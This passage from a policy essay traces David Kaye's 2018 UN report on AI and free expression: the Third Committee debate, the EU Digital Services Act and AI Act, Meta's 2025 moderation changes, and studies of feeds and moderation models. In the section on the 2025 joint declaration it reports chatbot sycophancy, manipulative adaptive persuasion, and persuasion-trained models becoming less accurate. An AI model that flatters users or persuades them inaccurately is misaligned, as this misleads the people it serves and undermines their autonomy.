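The person reviewing an appeal would still work for the company that removed the post. In his letter on the EU copyright proposal two months earlier, Kaye had criticised a complaints system that left companies to decide hard legal questions. The report asked states to ensure "effective external accountability mechanisms" (para. 63) but did not say whether users who lost an appeal could take their case to such a mechanism.

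### Regulation and ethics codes

Kaye was wary of a comprehensive AI law. He thought it might not suit a fast-moving field and might make up for its lack of detail with rules that were too strict or too loose (para. 42). He suggested that rules for particular sectors might be better, and that existing law, such as data protection, might even be enough. Yet he urged states to pursue schemes that would make businesses assess and audit their AI (para. 63).

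The two views are compatible, because a law can require a procedure without dictating what a system may do. Company law, for example, requires audited accounts without setting prices. But a duty on every business that uses AI would come close to the general law Kaye had doubted. His definition of AI is so broad that a local newspaper with a list of banned words for its comments page might need an impact assessment. An exemption for small or low-risk uses would solve this, but he did not propose one. He insisted that any AI regulation restricting expression be necessary and proportionate, and that governments consult widely before adopting it.

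The report covers competition policy in a single paragraph (para. 64). Kaye suggested regulating technology monopolies, making services work with one another (interoperability), and supporting network and device neutrality, which stop internet providers and device makers from favouring some services over others. This is rather brief, given how much of his concern about search engines rested on their dominance, and given that a competing service would offer dissatisfied users an alternative, which a pop-up notice would not.

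Citing the researcher Ben Wagner, Kaye argued that enthusiasm for ethics codes often implied resistance to regulation based on human rights (para. 46). He thought codes could help engineers apply human rights to particular design choices, and he wanted companies to consider professional standards for AI engineers (para. 48). But he held that ethics could not replace human rights law, which binds every state. A company writes its own ethics code, judges its own compliance and can change the code if complying becomes inconvenient.

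The argument is strongest against governments, which cannot meet a treaty obligation by publishing a list of values. It is weaker against companies, because the treaty, like a list of values, does not bind them directly, and they can drop human rights standards they adopted voluntarily. The main advantage of these standards over a company's own list is that other people wrote them, so the company cannot quietly change the wording.

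### The Third Committee, 22 October 2018

Kaye presented the report to the General Assembly's Third Committee on a Monday afternoon, between the UN's experts on freedom of religion and on foreign debt. The Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi had been murdered in Istanbul earlier that month, and attention was divided between the killing and AI. The official summary record, the United Nations' *Compte rendu analytique de la 28e séance* (2019), summarizes Kaye's opening statement in six paragraphs. Two deal with AI, three with attacks on journalists and other repression, and the last with his plans for the coming year, including a report on commercial spyware.

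Kaye said that AI should be as transparent as possible, so that people do not lose control of their rights to machines and those who program them. He also spoke about a murdered journalist in Malta, two Reuters journalists imprisoned in Myanmar, and the American president's description of journalists as enemies of the people. He found it hard to understand why UN bodies had not discussed an independent investigation into Khashoggi's death. The United Nations' *Women, Girls With Disabilities Denied Sexual Health Rights, Third Committee Expert Stresses* (2018), a press release on the day's meetings, adds that he counted 44 reporters killed that year and called grand commitments with little implementation "a recipe for cynicism".

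Sixteen delegations replied. Six of them (the United States, China, Tajikistan, Turkey, Iran and Ukraine) did not discuss AI at all in the United Nations record, and spoke mainly about press and internet freedom in their own or other countries. The European Union noticed that most of the recommendations concerned the private sector, and asked what states could do to help companies. Several other delegations had questions about AI:

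- Switzerland asked what to do about automatic filters that catch legitimate content along with the illegal or inappropriate. It also said that growing personalization ran counter to people's right to form their own opinions, which is more than Kaye had been willing to conclude.
- Latvia, for the Nordic and Baltic countries, asked how technology companies could do more to prevent discrimination, and whether there were good examples to follow.
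- Austria asked how states could help citizens understand what AI means for their rights.
- The United Kingdom wanted advice on bringing states, companies and civil society into a real dialogue, and on making sure that users' consent is informed when the algorithms are so complex.
- Mexico asked how states could develop a coherent regulatory policy on AI within the UN system. In the United Nations press release, the question is instead about a framework for AI in the private sector.
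- South Africa thought that international law on cyberspace had gaps, and asked how to deal with violations involving AI until states had filled them.

Kaye answered briefly and in fairly general terms. He said dialogue was essential because private companies develop most of the technology and many states will use it. He wanted civil society to take part because academics and think tanks had done much of the research on bias and opacity. He also stressed transparency, the ability to contest a decision, and recourse and compensation for people harmed. His call for compensation went a little further than the report, which asks for remedies but does not mention money. In reply to Switzerland's question, he said that transparency and remedies would matter more as people became less involved in moderation, because filters remove legitimate posts and do not necessarily catch illegitimate ones.

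That describes the problem more than it solves it. Kaye gave Latvia no examples and did not explain how to make consent informed or how the UN should coordinate regulation. South Africa's question was the most awkward for him because his report relied on the premise that existing human rights law covers AI. His reply on remedies did not address whether the law had gaps.

Two delegations criticised the report itself. Russia said that the report might interest the general public but was not what the Human Rights Council had in mind when it created the post to monitor freedom of expression around the world, and hoped that Kaye would work more responsibly in future. It is hard to believe that Russia wanted closer monitoring, and Kaye had just spent half his speech on such monitoring. Cuba complained that he had left out the ways developed states use AI to influence public opinion and destabilise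 governments. Much of the Cuban speech attacked the United States, but Cuba was right about the omission. Kaye's recommendations treat governments as buyers and regulators of AI, and hardly at all as propagandists.

### First reactions outside the Committee

Kaye told reporters it was time to "demystify" AI, according to UN News' *In a 'difficult year' for freedom of expression* (2018), which also covered his concern about Khashoggi. Digital Watch's *UN Special Rapporteur explores AI implications for human rights* listed the main recommendations without comment.

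European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published a longer, favourable summary, *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI's impact on human rights*, on 7 November 2018. It states some points more firmly than the report does. Kaye wrote that personalization "may" reinforce biases, while EDRi wrote that it "has been shown to" do so. EDRi also described the impact assessments as taking place before, during and after a system's use, which is a sensible reading of Kaye's inconsistent timing but not quite what he wrote. The summary does not criticise the report, even for leaving unclear who reviews an assessment and what follows from it.

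The Third Committee took up AI again in the same session, when it approved a resolution on privacy in the digital age without a vote. IISD reported that Brazil, which introduced the text with Germany, said it contained additional analysis of AI.

The argument over ethics codes continued in Paris in mid-November, at a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights and SDGs* (2018). Mexico's ambassador to UNESCO called for an ethical framework to guide people who find new uses for AI. Thomas Hughes, the director of ARTICLE 19, responded that industry was concentrating too narrowly on technical standards and ethical frameworks, and that such frameworks "have to be enforceable". Hughes also wanted people to ask why they were using AI at all, and to delay some uses until they worked better, whereas Kaye mostly assumed in his recommendations that the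 system would go ahead.

Sylvia Grundmann of the Council of Europe, whose study Kaye had cited often, went further than he did on legislation. She told the session that AI needed a regulatory framework, and that the Council hoped to have a well-developed draft of guidelines for governments and businesses by the end of the year.

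## What became of the recommendations and claims, 2019 to 2026

Much of what Kaye recommended in 2018 is now law in the European Union, but it is difficult to show that his report is the reason, because the laws closest to his recommendations do not mention it.

Mentions of the AI report are modest. The Secretary-General covered it in part of one sentence in the UN Human Rights Council's *Conclusions and recommendations of special procedures* (2019), in a survey of the 177 reports that UN experts had presented in 2018. Scholars such as Sander cite the AI report, and a Columbia University teaching site lists it for students as *Report on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Implications for Freedom of Expression*. We can't tell from these mentions whether an official or an engineer did anything differently because of the report.

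The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 matches Kaye's recommendations much more closely. Its preamble says the largest platforms should pay regard to the UN Guiding Principles, on which Kaye also relied, but it does not refer to his work. EU lawmakers also had earlier laws to draw on. The EU's 2016 data protection law required impact assessments for risky uses of data, and Germany's NetzDG required platforms to report on removals. Kaye himself had borrowed from AI Now and the Council of Europe. The similarities seem more likely to come from shared sources than from Kaye's direct influence, though his arguments may have helped.

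### The Digital Services Act

The Act covers platforms generally, but its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, which at least 10% of the EU population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first group of these had to comply from August 2023, and the rest of the industry from February 2024. Small firms are exempt from many of the duties, which addresses a problem that Kaye's broad definition of AI left open.

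| What Kaye asked for | What the Act requires | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when software makes a decision, and roughly why | Platforms must give reasons for removing or demoting a post that breaks the law or their rules, and disclose any automation (art. 17) | No notice when ordinary ranking buries a post |
| Publish figures on automated removals and appeals | Platforms must report on automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate (art. 15) | The Act prescribes no method for measuring error |
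| Have people review complaints | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software may not decide alone (art. 20) | Staff may still lean heavily on the software |
| Assess systems before using them | Very large platforms must assess risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact (art. 34) | Platforms assess themselves |
| Allow independent audits | Very large platforms must undergo an audit every year (art. 37) | Platforms choose and pay the auditors |

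The Act goes further than Kaye did in two respects. Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user (art. 38), and users who lose an appeal can take the dispute to a certified outside body (art. 21). That body's decision does not bind the platform, so it falls short of the court ruling Kaye wanted.

Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has been slow to start. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025. The breaches included a misleading "blue checkmark" and an advertising archive that researchers could not use properly (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Kaye had called disclosure about advertisers critical, so the fine enforces something he wanted. The largest fine up to July 2026 had little to do with expression. AliExpress was fined €550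 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

A case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is more informative about impact assessments. On 3 December 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments and remained largely unchanged. Kaye had left open what should follow a bad assessment. Under the Act, the platform must reduce the risk or face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the Commission opened these proceedings in April 2024 and, more than two and a half years later, has reached only a preliminary finding.

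Most of this enforcement concerns platforms that do too little about harm. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review from the campaign group CCDH, likewise concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. Kaye worried at least as much about wrongful removal of content. The closest thing to a result on wrongful removal came on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make its complaints systems easier to use (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). A year earlier, the Commission had objected that Meta's appeals process did not seem to let users explain themselves or supply evidence.

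Kaye's prediction that platforms would filter uploads for copyright also held up. The EU adopted the copyright directive in 2019, with the disputed article 13 renumbered as 17. Poland challenged the article, and in 2022 the EU's highest court agreed that large platforms would in practice have to filter uploads in advance, and that this limited freedom of expression. But the court rejected the argument that this made the measure disproportionate, and upheld the article because of its safeguards. It added that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

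### The AI Act

Kaye doubted that a comprehensive AI law was wise, but the EU passed one in 2024. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and some private firms, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must state whom the system may harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator. The article does not require outside review or public consultation, both of which Kaye thought essential.

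It also covers little of the information environment. An education ministry buying software to block extremist websites would probably not need an assessment, because the high-risk list for education includes uses such as admissions, marking and detecting cheating in exams. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms to the list, but the final law left them out.

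Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, so there is no enforcement record to judge the article by.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

Apart from changes in the law, the best test of whether Kaye persuaded anyone is how companies behave. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States, relax its rules on hate speech and reduce automated moderation. It replaced fact-checks with Community Notes, in which users write comments on misleading posts and rate one another's comments. A note appears if a diverse enough group of users finds it helpful. According to Just Security, nobody reviews the notes for accuracy, and Meta takes no action against a post that receives one.

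In explaining Meta's reasons, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. Meta's own estimate supports Kaye's claim that automated systems delete too much.

Meta responded by using automated scanning mainly for serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, relying more on users' reports for the rest, and requiring a higher confidence score before removing a post. That May, it said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%. These are Meta's own figures over a short period, and a small group can suffer a lot of harm without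 much change in the average. Still, the figures suggest that Meta reduced the problem Kaye had complained about most.

Kaye had asked companies to assess changes beforehand and consult the people affected. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had announced its changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior human rights due diligence. The Board told Meta to examine the effects, including whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries with armed conflicts. It was too late for an assessment to inform the decision, though it could still lead to corrections.

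The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was more worried about the hateful content itself. Global Issues' *It's not censorship to stop hateful online content, insists UN rights chief* (2025) quotes him as writing that "Regulating this content is not censorship". Kaye would not have disagreed in principle, but his report deals much more with posts that platforms wrongly remove than with posts they wrongly leave up.

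Meta was more careful about extending Community Notes to other countries, and asked the Oversight Board for advice first. The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, said that platforms adopting such systems "have a responsibility to undertake comprehensive human rights due diligence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. Kaye had proposed roughly the same trigger for review, the launch of an existing system in a new market, but Meta asked for this advice after the system was running in the market where it started.

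### Can software judge context now?

Kaye's statement that algorithms could not detect irony or judge cultural context is no longer true. A current language model can usually explain a joke and distinguish a slur from a complaint about it, in many languages. One model can now also translate, search, write, moderate and hold a conversation, so Kaye's division of AI into narrow tools is out of date, and general AI was closer than he supposed.

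A system that can judge context may still do so unreliably, and the systems platforms use may not do so at all. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate, much as Instagram's DeepText had done with "Mexican" eight years earlier. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed indirect expressions of hatred.

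In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including general language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Some systems treated slurs as hateful regardless of context, while others took it into account. The same post could therefore be left up on one platform and removed from another if they used different models.

Both studies tested systems that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. But checking billions of posts with the best model would be expensive, and many platforms will presumably use a smaller one. Both studies also used English, and performance may well be worse in languages with less training data.

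If many platforms rely on the same few language models, a user whose dialect one of them misreads cannot escape the errors by moving to a competitor, and better accuracy does not solve this problem. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a civil society study of moderation with language models, was meant to help both developers and platforms carry out their own impact assessments. Involving both seems right, since a platform that rents a model may know little about how its developer trained it.

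### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Kaye's claims about personalization rested on thin evidence, and researchers have since tested its effects in experiments. Around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. After three months, they found no significant effect on political polarization, which is evidence against the view that ranking was driving people apart.

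Piccardi and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, reordered people's feeds instead of switching the ranking off. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts up or down the users' feeds if a language model judged that the posts expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. The effect on one person is small, but a platform ranks posts for millions of people over much longer than ten days. It is unknown whether the effect would grow, level off or fade over that time.

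In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues; for example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them. This may help explain the earlier null result at Meta, where users had spent years with a ranked feed before the researchers removed it.

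Neither of X's feeds significantly changed polarization or party loyalty. Together, the experiments support Kaye's general suspicion that ranking influences opinions, but not the idea that feeds inevitably keep everyone in their existing views. They also do not settle his legal question, because a newspaper's front page might also shift its readers' opinions by two points, and nobody thinks that violates an absolute right.

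### The 2025 joint declaration

On 24 October 2025, four freedom of expression monitors, from the UN, the OSCE (a European security organisation), the Organization of American States and the African human rights commission, issued the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. The declaration does not cite Kaye's 2018 report, but much of its content is similar. The monitors warn about opaque ranking, biased data, microtargeting and the removal of too much content, and recommend transparency, competition, due diligence and remedies.

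They are firmer than Kaye on what governments should require. They say regulation should at least require due diligence at every stage of an AI system's life, with independent external scrutiny. They want companies to publish the results, and they ask investors not to fund projects without adequate safeguards. They also tell public officials not to use AI for disinformation or propaganda, which addresses the gap Cuba pointed out in 2018.

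Kaye wanted people to review complaints, but the monitors ask for less. The declaration recommends human oversight of a review when the context is difficult or the penalty is severe, and leaves the rest to software. This is more realistic at the scale of a large platform, provided that someone can reliably tell which cases are difficult.

Generative AI accounts for most of the new material. The monitors warn of "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and mirror their beliefs, and of persuasion that adapts to a person over time. A news feed can only choose among posts other people have written, whereas a chatbot can answer each objection as the user raises it. The best evidence suggests that this danger is real but that personalization is not its main source. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion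 with conversational AI*. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness much more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The monitors also abandoned Kaye's caution about the right to form opinions. They state that AI "unacceptably intrudes" on an absolute right where it undermines human autonomy or creativity. It is still not obvious how a court could apply this. A writing assistant may well make some people less creative, but it would be odd for the law to treat that like forced re-education.

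The other large addition is media economics. The monitors point out that AI companies have used journalists' work for training, often without consent or payment, and that AI search increasingly comes between publishers and their readers. If an AI summary answers a reader's question, fewer people visit the site that paid for the reporting, a problem that pop-up notices and appeals procedures would not address.

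### Irene Khan's final report, June 2026

Khan, Kaye's successor, ended her term with a report dated 11 June 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'*, she criticised large technology companies for relaxing moderation and cutting fact-checking without adequate due diligence. She also raised the loss of readers and advertising to AI summaries, and the risk that chatbots would form manipulative relationships with children. But she opposed blanket age bans on social media as potentially disproportionate and ineffective.

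Khan's remedies overlap with Kaye's, but she gave competition much more weight. At a press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she said that "breaking the monopoly must be a priority", because governments cannot effectively regulate companies of this size. As an example, she said that one company's revenue exceeds the GDP of 130 countries. Her argument does not depend on this comparison, which exaggerates somewhat because revenue and GDP measure different things.

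Khan was also less confident than Kaye that states would protect people from companies. She thought some governments were working with companies to restrict speech, blurring the line between regulator and regulated. She also criticised American pressure on countries that regulate technology firms, according to Dawn's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'*. Yet she kept Kaye's legal premise, insisting that human rights law has no gaps and that political will is lacking. Her answer is clearer than the one Kaye gave South Africa in 2018, but it would not satisfy critics such as Douek.

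The Human Rights Council discussed the report on 17 June. GICJ, a Geneva campaign group, describes the reception as mostly friendly. The EU cited the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as examples of safeguards, and the Netherlands said that AI was fundamentally reshaping the information environment. India complained of "persistent biases and inconsistencies" and said that states need tools against cybercrime, child exploitation and disinformation. China objected mainly to what Khan had written about its domestic policies, including Hong Kong's national security law, rather than about AI, and accused her of relying on misinformation. Russia and Türkiye both took up her theme of states and technology companies converging, and applied it to other countries.

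Khan told reporters that almost all the governments had supported her, and asked, "what are you going to do about it now?" Some UN work has continued in the same direction. The day after the debate, the High Commissioner published a study that makes human rights due diligence the central idea in governing AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

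The Council has extended the Special Rapporteur's mandate for three years. Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, who now holds the post, opened a consultation in 2026 on what its priorities should be.
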